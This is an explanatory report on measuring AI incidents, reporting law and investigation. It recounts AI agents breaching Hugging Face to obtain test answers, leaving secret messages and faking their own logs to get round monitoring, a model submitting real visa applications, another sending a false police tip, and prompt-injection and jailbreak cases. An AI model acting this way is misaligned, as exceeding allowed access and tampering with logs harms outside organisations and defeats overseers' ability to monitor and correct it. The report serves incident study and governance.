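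The OECD's total grew by about 24 entries a day between mid-September and December, but many of these are not events in which AI hurt anyone. The hazards listed in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* on 1 December included a forecast that AI could crash the world's asset prices and a plan to put a data centre in orbit. One entry labelled as an incident combined a cyberattack on the Canadian government with a test in which OpenAI models broke into a simulated network. The Canadian attack also had its own entry.

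*Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD working paper, sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage rather than relying on the total. Some shares rose, some fell, and others rose only temporarily. These shares reflect journalists' attention, which may differ from where harm was growing.

The MIT tracker adds no events of its own, so it doesn't provide independent evidence of a trend in the AI Incident Database, but it does show how the mix of records has changed. Systems that generate images, voices or video now account for about half of reported incidents, and the share of incidents caused deliberately has grown. The share due to AI systems that weren't capable or reliable enough fell between 2021 and 2025. The number of such failures could still have risen, because a large increase in fraud records would shrink every other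 category's share.

### Why a rising line need not mean more harm

Suppose AI systems cause 100 harmful events every year, and newspapers cover 10% of them in the first year and 20% in the second. A database that relies on newspapers will have 10 records for the first year and 20 for the second, so its count doubles while the number of events stays the same. A steady count can be just as misleading. If the number of events doubled from 100 to 200 while coverage fell from 20% to 10%, the database would have 20 records for each year.

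The records also reveal nothing about how much people used the systems. Suppose people used them a million times in the first year and two million times in the second. The 100 events would then mean one harmful event per 10,000 uses in the first year and one per 20,000 in the second. The number of records is the product of three things:

records = uses × harm per use × share recorded

- First year: 1,000,000 × 1/10,000 × 10% = 10
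- Second year: 2,000,000 × 1/20,000 × 20% = 20

The systems caused half as much harm per use, but the number of records doubled. Someone deciding whether a product is safe enough would want to know the harm per use, while a police force deciding how many fraud investigators to hire would care more about the total number of victims.

Attention to AI has changed a lot, so the share of incidents that gets recorded may have changed too. If that share had stayed the same, the trend in records would match the trend in incidents, even with most incidents missing. The OECD notes that incidents seem to get more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. This suggests that some of the rise in recorded incidents comes from journalists writing more about AI in general. The falling share doesn't show that AI is getting safer, because the number of articles about AI is a poor measure of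 how much people use it.

The same problem affects counts from social media. The Loss of Control Observatory recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost double the number in June, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). OpenAI's agents were in the news that month for breaking into Hugging Face, which may have made people more likely to post about their own AI systems misbehaving.

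Some harms are much more likely than others to enter a database. Mengesha and colleagues note that databases built from news contain too many sudden, dramatic events reported in English and too few slow or widespread harms. In 2021 McGregor warned of a bias towards particular companies. Staff at the Partnership on AI's member organisations had supplied much of the early data, which helped put Google, Facebook and Amazon among the most frequently reported companies.

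### Estimating what nobody recorded

Researchers can sometimes estimate the number of missing events by comparing two lists. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking some fish, releasing them and seeing how many turn up in a second catch.

Suppose one list has 60 events, another has 50, and 15 events are on both. The first list then contains 30% of the second list's events. If the second list is a fair sample of all events, the first list should contain about 30% of all events, so the total would be about 60 ÷ 0.30, or 200. Together the lists contain 95 different events, so about 105 would be missing from both.

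Multiplying the sizes of two lists and dividing by the number of events they share gives an estimate of the total number of events, but this works only if being on one list doesn't make an event more likely to be on the other. Lists that draw on the same news don't meet this condition. Suppose there are 200 events but newspapers cover only 100, and both lists come entirely from newspapers. Lists of 60 and 50 would then share about 30 events, because each is a sample of the same 100. The estimate would be 60 × 50 ÷ 30 = 100, which is the number of events that newspapers covered. The other 100 had no chance of appearing on either list, so comparing the lists can't reveal them.

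The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor both depend mainly on news, so an estimate of total incidents based on them would probably be too low. But if researchers fail to recognise that two records describe the same event, they will count too few shared events and overestimate the total.

*The Agent Incident Registry* collected cases from 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and other databases. It found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, leaving 487 records. It did not use the duplicates to estimate the total number of incidents, because its sources overlapped and were not random samples.

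### Separating harm from use

Mengesha and colleagues propose estimating harm and use separately for two periods. They begin by specifying who is at risk, what exposes them, what counts as harm and which period they are studying. They use direct measurements if these exist, combine partial sources if they don't, and otherwise ask experts for a plausible range. If that range spans more than a factor of 100, they decline to give an estimate. They then classify the trend in one of four ways, or as "unclassifiable" if the evidence is too weak:

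- Escalating: exposure and harm per exposure are both rising.
- Mitigating: exposure is rising but harm per exposure is falling.
- Concentrating: exposure is falling but harm per exposure is rising.
- Receding: both are falling.

They tried this on American users who turned to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. The researchers combined this with estimates of how many Americans used chatbots, and assumed that people used other companies' chatbots in the same way. They estimated about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The estimated number in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million.

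The number of bad responses therefore rose greatly, but their share of these conversations fell from about 60% to a third. The researchers classified the trend as mitigating. Someone who saw only the rising count could easily conclude that chatbots were handling these conversations worse.

The incident databases were little help in estimating the scale. Matching records in the AI Incident Database implied two cases of harm in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from two general stories, one of them about OpenAI's own figures.

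The conclusion that chatbots improved is fairly weak. Using rough guesses about the errors in their estimates, the researchers gave "mitigating" a probability of 59%, "unclassifiable" 32% and "escalating" 10%. The estimates of how often chatbots responded badly also depend on OpenAI's assessment of its own models. OpenAI's share of users fell from about 80% to 60% over the two years, so any difference between its chatbot and the others affects the later figures more. Character-based chatbots, which are popular with teenagers, may behave quite differently.

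Deliberate attacks are even harder to measure, because attackers don't report how often they try and fail. Cyberattacks and deepfake scams were both unclassifiable under this method.

### Borrowing from public health

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach but classifies each kind of harm by the stage it has reached. The six phases are no known cases; rare; rapidly expanding; common and uncontrolled; common but controlled; and rare and controlled. Health officials used phases like these during the Covid-19 pandemic, when they had to act before they had reliable case numbers.

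The researchers first corrected the counts for reporting delays, amount of use and media attention, then used statistical models to look for phase changes. Their data on self-driving cars covered 75 incidents from the AI Incident Database between July 2014 and February 2025, with an average reporting delay of 170 days. They could check these results unusually well because California requires companies testing self-driving cars to report collisions and publishes the miles driven.

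The models were not good enough to determine the phase by themselves. More than half the months had no recorded incidents, so the models had little data to draw on. Abraham and colleagues conclude that panels of experts should decide the phase, using the corrected data and the models as evidence. This seems sensible, though outsiders may find it harder to check a panel's judgement than a calculation. Most kinds of AI also have no equivalent of California's mileage data. For deepfakes, the researchers had to estimate use from the popularity of eight open-source software projects.

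They also describe how easily people mistake an editor's impression for a measurement. In early 2026 the AI Incident Database published a blog post calling deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian reported in a headline that a "study" had found such fraud happening on an industrial scale.

### Who discloses agent failures

*The Agent Incident Registry* shows how much a statistic can depend on where records come from. Somebody suffered real harm in 81 (24%) of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted. The full catalogue of 487 records shows that this percentage cannot be taken as the share of all agent failures that do harm.

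| How the event became public | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks or attempted attacks in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failures without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerabilities that researchers disclosed | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstrations | 86 | 3 |

Researchers usually disclose a vulnerability before anyone exploits it, so the overall share of harmful events falls whenever they publish more. Removing the ten websites that supplied the most records raised that share from 24% to 40%.

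The registry can't show whether more independent agents are more dangerous, because its records on different types of agent come from different mixes of sources. Real harm occurred in 8% of the records on assistants, which mostly respond to a user's requests, and in 54% of those on fully autonomous agents. But 76 of the 83 records on assistants came from researchers' disclosures and demonstrations. When the researchers adjusted the full catalogue so that each type of agent had the same mix of sources, the figures were 42% for assistants and 45% for fully autonomous agents.

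The counts are better evidence about gaps in testing. In each of InjecAgent's 1,054 security tests for agents, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. The registry has 92 failures with no attacker, 87 of which did real harm, so an agent could pass every InjecAgent test and still delete a customer's database. The researchers' employer sells security products for agents, which gives it an interest in finding such gaps, but readers can check this one against the individual records.

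### Which questions the records can answer

A company can use incident records to identify past failures to test for, even when many other incidents are missing from the records. The records can also provide a minimum count of events if someone has removed duplicates and stories that don't describe a specific event.

Incident counts can't show how common a harm is, which country has the most of it or which company's AI is safest. ChatGPT appeared in 35 of the 346 incidents from 2025, while Grok, Claude and Gemini appeared in 11 each. But ChatGPT had far more users, and most of the records didn't name a particular AI system.

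Incident records can help show whether a harm is becoming more frequent only if researchers also know how much people use the technology and how the chance of an event being reported has changed. Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and company data for harms that are very common or mostly private. They had OpenAI's figures on chatbot conversations about suicide, but as of May 2026 Google had not published what share of Gemini's users have such conversations.

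## Reporting and investigating serious incidents

Public databases get most of their information about AI failures from the news. The companies that build and run AI systems know much more, such as what the user typed, what the system did next and what engineers changed afterwards, but they rarely share it.

### Why companies keep their records to themselves

McGregor thinks the main reason is legal. Under American tort law, which lets people sue over injuries and losses, a plaintiff must prove harm to win damages. An incident record describes a harm and often explains what caused it. Plaintiffs can demand a company's relevant internal documents through a process called discovery. A frank report on why a chatbot encouraged a user to hurt himself might help engineers prevent a second case, but it might also be the best evidence for his family's lawsuit.

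The legal risk to companies grew in March 2026, when a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction. The parties to around 2,000 other lawsuits were waiting for the result. McGregor thinks courts may come to treat AI systems, like social media, as products that can be defective.

Companies still collect a lot of similar information as user complaints, bug reports and lists of model flaws, without explicitly labeling anything a harm. McGregor advises them to have their own lawyers turn incidents into new engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. This could make one company's products safer, but it wouldn't help competitors avoid the same mistakes.

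Governments could collect the records instead, as they do for aircraft accidents and the side effects of drugs. But they have no tradition of tracking harm from software, and the American agency that collects data on dangerous consumer products still faces disputes over its authority to collect it. McGregor therefore wants governments to begin with security incidents, which are easier to collect. That would leave out much of what his own database holds, including the case of the man arrested over a mistranslated greeting.

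Fear of lawsuits can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed embarrassing incidents in 2026. But some of these disclosures came after outsiders had learned part of what happened. For example, Hugging Face had announced the attack on its systems before OpenAI took responsibility.

AI developers including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also have a private agreement to share information, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The agreement covers vulnerabilities, attacks on frontier models and capabilities that could do large-scale harm, so it would not cover most incidents in public databases. In November 2025 it was unclear how the companies were using it.

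### Making it safer to report

One way to get more reports is to protect the people who file them, as NASA does for pilots. McGregor wants AI companies to adopt the same "blameless" approach, treating the first failure of each kind as a chance to learn.

The EU has taken a small step in this direction. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI signed in 2025, states that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing" (Hennis, 2026, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*). This may reassure a company that is unsure whether an event counts, but it probably wouldn't stop an American court from looking at the report.

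California keeps reports confidential. According to CalMatters (2025), nobody can obtain them through a public records request. The state's emergency office shares them with the legislature and the governor, and may remove some information first. The drawback is that other developers can't read them. Sharing reports without identifying details, as NASA does, would be harder for frontier AI because so few companies build these models that readers could often guess which one had failed.

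CSET proposes combining three kinds of reporting. Companies would have to report certain incidents promptly and could report others voluntarily, and members of the public would have an easy way to report what happened to them. An independent agency would investigate the most significant cases. The public channel matters because a company may not know about a harm until the person who suffered it complains. But Sidhu and colleagues found little work on how to help people who don't understand the technology report incidents.

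*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine cases from safety-critical industries to set out what the designers of such a system have to decide: what the system is for, who reports and to whom, which incidents count, how close to harm an event must come, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters can stay anonymous, and what happens afterwards.

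### What the law requires

Europe and California have made some reporting compulsory. In the EU AI Act, a provider is roughly the company that develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market. High-risk systems are those the Act regulates most closely, including many used in hiring and policing. The definitions and deadlines in the table come from Sidhu and colleagues, except the deadline for general-purpose models, which comes from Hennis.

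| Law | Who reports | What triggers the duty | To whom | How fast | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A serious incident | National authorities, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | From December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | A serious incident | AI Office | "Without undue delay" | Since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
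| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | A critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Now |

Under the AI Act, a serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to actual harm, so near misses do not count. The harm must be death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

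California's critical safety incidents are narrower in most respects. The law lists four:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or changes or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and does harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

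Only the deception clause can apply before anyone has been hurt. New York's RAISE Act originally covered incidents tied to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. Its final version uses California's definition instead, so an event too minor to report in California would probably be too minor to report in New York.

California's law also lets the emergency office recognise future federal reporting rules if they are about as strict as the state's own, or stricter. Even without an incident, large developers must send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

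### Europe's delay

The EU AI Act's *Article 73* was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the EU postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

Article 73's duty to report serious incidents binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the new regulation postpones the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk. The regulation doesn't name Article 73 itself among the postponed rules, but Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, tells companies that the duty starts on the later dates. If a hiring tool illegally discriminates against applicants in early 2027, its provider will therefore probably have no duty under Article 73 to report it.

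The July regulation also changed who receives some reports. A company that builds both a general-purpose model and a high-risk system based on it will usually report to the AI Office, which passes the information to a national authority. This should help the Office notice the same fault in products sold in several countries.

The separate duty for general-purpose models did not change. Hennis notes that companies that sign the code of practice must reassess their whole safety framework if serious incidents or near misses suggest that the risks are no longer acceptable. The Act itself never mentions near misses, so it doesn't require companies to report them to the AI Office.

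### What goes into a report

The OECD published a common framework for reporting AI incidents in 2025. It has 29 criteria and uses the OECD's own definition of an incident. The OECD can't require anyone to use it, but hopes that governments and companies everywhere will treat it as a benchmark. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) set out a draft form for high-risk systems. In the guidance, the Commission said it wanted to match the OECD's framework wherever possible. According to McGregor, the framework also prompted work on incident standards at ISO and at ETSI, a European standards body.

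The forms still collect different information. If a hospital's AI system recommended a dangerous dose of a drug, the Commission's draft form would identify the exact product by its serial number and software version. The OECD's would collect more detail on how the hospital was using the system, how independently the system acted and whether it was connected to other AI systems. CSET's proposed form would collect more technical documents, as well as information on how often the harm occurs and whether it can be remedied.

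The Commission's draft and the OECD's framework also treat causes differently. Under the draft, the first report covers only what went wrong and the likely cause, and a final report gives the full explanation. Under the framework, a report covers from the start whether the AI was a direct cause or one of several, and whether people relied on it too much, misused it or made a mistake. It then covers faults in the data, the model and the wider system.

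The Commission's approach suits short deadlines better. A company with two days to report a power cut is unlikely to know yet whether bad training data caused it, and will guess if the form requires an answer. The OECD's detailed categories become more useful after an investigation, because they make it easier to compare causes across incidents.

The Commission asks for an incident's end date but doesn't define it, so one company might give the day it fixed the software and another the day people stopped being harmed. Sidhu and colleagues suggest that whoever files a report mark each date as known, estimated or unknown.

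### The breach of Hugging Face

About 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, according to Mission Local, which relied on an investigation by METR. The agents were in effect trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test that OpenAI had given them. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing, KQED reported.

At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said the event "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. Most of the law's definition of a reportable incident clearly doesn't apply, since nobody has reported a death or injury and the damage was far from catastrophic.

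The clause on deception is harder to rule out. METR found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks like an attempt to get round monitoring. They did this during a test of hacking rather than deception. Whether the clause applies may depend on whether the behaviour showed a "materially increased" catastrophic risk, which is a matter of judgement. METR published its investigation, the fullest outside account of the event, on 26 August, more than two weeks after the hearing. California had already decided that the event was too minor to report, and the officials may not have known about the faked logs.

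The EU heard about the breach much sooner. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's public statement, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had notified it, according to EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene "buena colaboración" con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*.

It is less clear whether the AI Act required this. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the breach was reportable but that similar ones in future may not be. Other lawyers doubt that the Act applies, and it does exempt research and testing before a model goes on the market. However, one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, had been released, which makes the exemption harder to apply to the whole event. Even if the Act applies, someone would have to show one of the four harms. Serious harm to property seems the most likely, if breaking into a company's computer systems counts.

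The EU AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information after finding that what they had volunteered was insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews. The requests concerned the Hugging Face breach and a separate case in which an Anthropic model got into three outside organisations. They covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

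Two other incidents show how unclear the European threshold is. Between 11 May and 2 July, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems saved results and left hints for later agents on DseWiki, a German site for software developers. Four researchers attributed 14,666 edits to 3,103 agents, according to Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad provocado por agentes autónomos* (2026). OpenAI filed an incident report with the Commission, although Hennis finds it hard to fit the event under any of the four harms.

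A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI did not file a formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. OpenAI may have had good reasons for treating the two cases differently, but outsiders can't check them without a clearer reporting threshold or the reports themselves. The Commission could help by publishing examples of events that providers of general-purpose models must report, including some in which an agent did little damage.

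### The visa applications

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed an incident that did even less damage. During a test, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised.

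Anthropic told the government about this, though neither European duty in the table seems to cover it. Article 73 isn't yet in effect, and 20 incomplete forms don't seem to count as serious harm to property or a disruption of critical infrastructure. California's law doesn't seem to cover it either, because nobody was hurt and nothing suggests that the model was trying to deceive Anthropic.

The incident is still worth studying because it gives the developer a chance to prevent serious harm. Next time, a model might make the same mistake on a live website where a submission moves money or cancels someone's benefits.

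A few days after the disclosure, the October guidance from NIST and two security agencies introduced a definition that does fit. A "super intelligence control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the operator's rules, controls or security measures, even if no one outside the company is affected. An event that only created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident is a control near miss.

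The guidance distinguishes control incidents from ordinary cyberattacks by whether the AI system is the source of the problem or its target, though an event can be both. The Hugging Face breach looks like a control incident for OpenAI, whose agents went beyond their task, and a cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face. If an outsider had tricked the agents into attacking, the breach would not primarily be a control incident under the guidance. The distinction is useful because a company whose agents act on their own needs different fixes from one whose agents follow outsiders' instructions.

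Another incident that Anthropic disclosed shows the limits of reporting deadlines. In July, one of its models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay, but most of it came before Anthropic knew about the tip. A deadline of 15 days, or even one day, does little good if it starts only when the company discovers the incident. Developers also need to monitor their agents closely enough to discover such actions quickly.

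### Washington's plans

After Anthropic's disclosure, the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to repair any harm. At its first formal meeting, it put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents. The process would cover more than the October guidance does, including cases where someone tricks a model into misbehaving.

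Hoefer described the government as still building this system in early November. Unlike SB 53, a task force's announcement does not create a legal duty with a defined trigger and penalties. Companies may comply anyway, since the same administration has shown that it can cut off their foreign customers. But they will need to know what counts as an incident, because a demand to disclose everything immediately could lead to many trivial reports and to arguments over the important ones.

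As introduced in Congress in June 2026, H.R. 9333 would define terms including "vulnerability", "hazard", "misuse" and "safety incident", and set out a path to federal reporting. McGregor likes that it begins with voluntary measures, which would let the government extend its experience with security reports before taking on more contested harms. He also expects hard bargaining over the terms and thresholds. H.R. 9333 faces the same January deadline as the bill to establish the US centre in law.

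Voluntary reporting is a sensible first step for near misses, since nobody yet knows how many there are. It is less suited to incidents like the Hugging Face breach, where the company at fault may have the most to lose from reporting candidly.

### What an investigator needs

Authorities learn from a report that an incident happened, but to find out why, they need evidence that usually only the developer has. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the possible causes of agent incidents into three groups, borrowing from methods that aviation investigators use for human error. The table applies these groups to the visa applications.

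| Cause | What it includes | Questions about the visa applications |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, training methods, the developer's standing instructions, and the software around the model | Had training rewarded the model for finishing a task by any available route? |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the information available | Why did the practice form fail, and why could the model reach the real one? |
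| Cognitive errors | Failures to notice, understand, decide or act properly | Did the model fail to realise that the form was real, or realise it and carry on? |

"Cognitive" here describes behaviour that an investigator can observe, and doesn't imply that an agent thinks like a person. Each answer would suggest a different remedy. Blocking the test environment's access to live government websites would have prevented these applications, whatever the model understood. But if the model knew the form was real and submitted it anyway, the larger problem would remain in its next task even with one website blocked.

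Ezell and colleagues applied their framework to EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Researchers had found that an email containing hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal private data. Public documents showed that Copilot's software had failed to filter out the instructions, but not whether the model had mistaken them for a request from its user or had recognised them as suspicious and obeyed anyway. An investigator would need the company's records to find out.

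The most important of these are the activity logs, which record all of the agent's inputs and outputs, including its written reasoning. An agent usually consists of a model and several other programs, so investigators need a log for each. Otherwise they may blame the model for a mistake in the program that passed it a web page. The written reasoning can reveal a false assumption or a plan to cheat, but it doesn't always match how the model reached its decision.

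Investigators also need to know exactly which version of the model ran and with what settings, so that they can try to reproduce the failure. A record of recent changes helps too, as it would have when OpenAI released an update in April 2025 that made one of its models excessively flattering. The company thought that several changes that had each looked beneficial might have caused the problem in combination. An outsider without the list of changes would have had little chance of working that out.

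Finally, they need details of the tools the agent used. In the visa case, these would include the error message from the practice form, the agent's permissions, and the state of the State Department's page before and after each submission. Some of this may be in the logs, but the website's owner may hold the rest.

Much of this material is private. Ezell and colleagues therefore suggest that the first report include only a redacted log, the model version and basic information about the tools. The developer would keep the complete records and show them to investigators if the case warranted it. For the most serious cases, investigators might need to work with the model itself, perhaps at the developer's offices.

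This works only if the records still exist. In 2025 Anthropic kept users' inputs and the model's outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its policies. Anthropic and OpenAI had also agreed to store nothing for some business customers. If a customer's agent had sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police, a 30-day log could have been deleted before anyone noticed. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping logs for longer when agents do riskier work, such as spending a user's money. Longer storage puts more private conversations at risk, so it makes sense to limit it to such cases.

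Records can also be unreliable, as METR's finding about the faked logs shows. Under the October guidance, developers should keep logs that are hard to tamper with. For agents, this has to mean logs the agent can't edit.

### Who should investigate

OpenAI knows its own systems best, but it also has the most to gain from a narrow explanation of what went wrong. METR, an outside group, worked on the Hugging Face breach. According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 paper from the AI policy research group GovAI, the limited and voluntary investigations of recent incidents produced concrete lessons but left important questions open.

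GovAI wants to require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. It also wants to extend reporting to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal company use. These changes would have mattered most in 2026, because the Hugging Face breach and the visa applications both began in tests.

The main objection to reporting near misses is their number. An AI agent may ignore an instruction many times a day without consequence, and a small government office can't read a report about each one. A threshold based on what the agent did would reduce the number of reports. For instance, a developer might have to report whenever an agent acts on a real outside system without permission, whether or not it does any damage. This would exclude an agent that breaks a rule inside a sealed test.

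GovAI also wants laws to specify what data developers must preserve as evidence, and a more reliable way to trace an agent to whoever is running it. Hugging Face could stop the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible, but nobody could question the developer until OpenAI recognised that the intrusion came from its own test.

The EU now has some of the powers an investigator would need. Under the July regulation, the AI Office can order a company to explain its AI systems and give access to them, to preserve data, and to let officials inspect its premises. It can also appoint independent experts. But these powers apply mainly to systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and inspectors can enter only premises inside the EU, so they could not enter a laboratory in San Francisco. GovAI's complaint also still applies, because no rule requires an independent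 investigation.

In the United States, CSET's proposed agency would resemble the National Transportation Safety Board. Keeping investigators separate from regulators has an extra advantage for AI, because a regulator or government institute that had approved a company's safeguards would have a conflict of interest in investigating why they later failed.

An investigation would still create the kind of document McGregor says companies fear. GovAI recommends trying "safe harbour" arrangements, which give a company some legal protection if it reports early and candidly. Protection that covered everything connected with an incident could leave an injured person with no way to prove what happened. A better arrangement would keep the company's report out of court, so that it could explain its mistake without adding to its legal risk, but let victims obtain the underlying logs as evidence.

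GovAI would also require developers to plan how to fix a failure, have someone check that they did so, and make sure the rest of the industry hears about it. EU rules don't require developers to routinely share these lessons with each other. After the Hugging Face breach, other developers had to rely largely on what OpenAI, Hugging Face and METR chose to publish.

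## How tests and incident records change policy

A government does not have to change its policy when an institute publishes a worrying test result or a company files an incident report. Ministers also cite evidence for decisions they have already made, so a citation does little to show that the evidence influenced them. It is more useful to compare a government's plans before and after the evidence arrived, and check whether the changes match what the testers or investigators found.

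### Five routes to a decision

| Route | What would show that the evidence mattered | What people often mistake for it |
|---|---|---|
| Private advice to ministers | Papers showing that a minister changed a plan after the advice | A speech that quotes the advice |
| Fixes by developers | An attack that worked before the fix and fails when testers repeat it | A company's thanks to its testers |
| Technical standards | Drafts or minutes that trace a clause to particular findings | Similar wording, or experts who sat on both bodies |
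| Scientific synthesis | A decision that follows the synthesis where it contradicts the government's earlier view | A line in a ministerial letter |
| New law | A duty that was missing from earlier plans and fits the event | A politician who mentions the event while presenting a bill already planned |

Private advice is the hardest to check. The UK institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister, so findings can reach him without being published. One letter to Andy Burnham from the AI Security Institute (2026), dated 29 November, did become public. The next day Burnham quoted its conclusion to a parliamentary committee: AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, though the institute was "highly uncertain". He said he wanted the G20 countries to agree a compact on AI at their 2027 summit, which Britain will host, according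 to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

Burnham was evidently acting before the date on the letter, although this looks like advice turning into policy. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, perhaps because the institute's staff had already given him the same advice in private.

Fixes by developers are easier to trace. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported in its safety document that the UK institute had found several jailbreaks. One got past every layer of protection, and OpenAI was patching it, according to *New GPT-5 Launch Exposes Australia's AI Safety Deficit* (EIN Presswire, 2025), a campaign group's press release. Unless somebody else had reported the same jailbreak, the institute's work led directly to that patch. This does not show that the patch worked, and OpenAI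 acknowledged that people might discover more universal jailbreaks after release.

The main scientific synthesis is the International AI Safety Report, by independent experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its first full edition came out in January 2025. The report gathers evidence for policymakers and makes no specific policy recommendations, according to its *Second key update* (2025). The UK institute's Frontier AI Trends Report doesn't make any either, according to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. This probably makes both reports easier for governments with different politics to accept, but it also makes their influence hard to trace, because there are no recommendations to compare with what governments later did.

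In 2025 the British technology secretary, Kyle, cited the synthesis in *Letter AI Security Institute* to support the view that risks might come from AI models themselves as well as from people misusing them. But the institute's founding paper had already listed loss of control as something to test in 2023, more than a year before the first full edition of the synthesis. In this case the synthesis seems to have supported an existing policy.

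### After the Mythos evaluation

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and the UK institute found that the model could take over a small, weakly defended network. Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* points out that the institute could compare the model with earlier ones on equal terms because it had been running the same kinds of test since 2023. Ministers could not have got such an independent comparison from Anthropic's own announcement.

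UK ministers used the institute's test of Mythos within days. On 15 April, the technology secretary and the security minister told business leaders that the institute had found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model it had previously assessed (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026, *AI cyber threats*). They asked boards to discuss cyber risk regularly and rehearse for a serious attack. They also asked firms to obtain Cyber Essentials, a government-backed security certificate, and to sign up for free warnings from the National Cyber Security Centre. By their own account, they recommended the same precautions against ordinary attacks, so the test gave them a reason to write to businesses urgently but did little to change their advice.

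Kendall and Jarvis wrote in their letter that frontier model capabilities were doubling every four months. The institute's February estimate was 4.7 months, and it covered only the length of the cyber tasks that models could complete. Doubling every four months would mean eightfold growth in a year instead of almost sixfold. The ministers may have had a newer figure, but a company director could not tell from the letter which measure of capability was doubling.

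Ofcom, the communications regulator, followed on 21 April with a letter to operators of essential services, *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI* (Black, 2026). In it, Black described Mythos as only "incrementally more capable" at exploiting weaknesses. Both descriptions have some basis, since AISI had reported continued improvement on capture-the-flag challenges and significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. Black told the operators to assess the risks from frontier models and act on them under their existing security duties, and said Ofcom would contact them to check progress. Her letter carried more weight than the ministers' because those duties are legally binding.

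On 15 May the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Bank of England and the Treasury warned financial firms that current AI models could already do more than a skilled human attacker, faster and at lower cost. The institute's April result does not support so broad a claim on its own, because the simulated company had no active defenders. Baker McKenzie's *FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026) notes that the statement added no new requirements, but the statement did show firms how the FCA expected them to apply existing ones.

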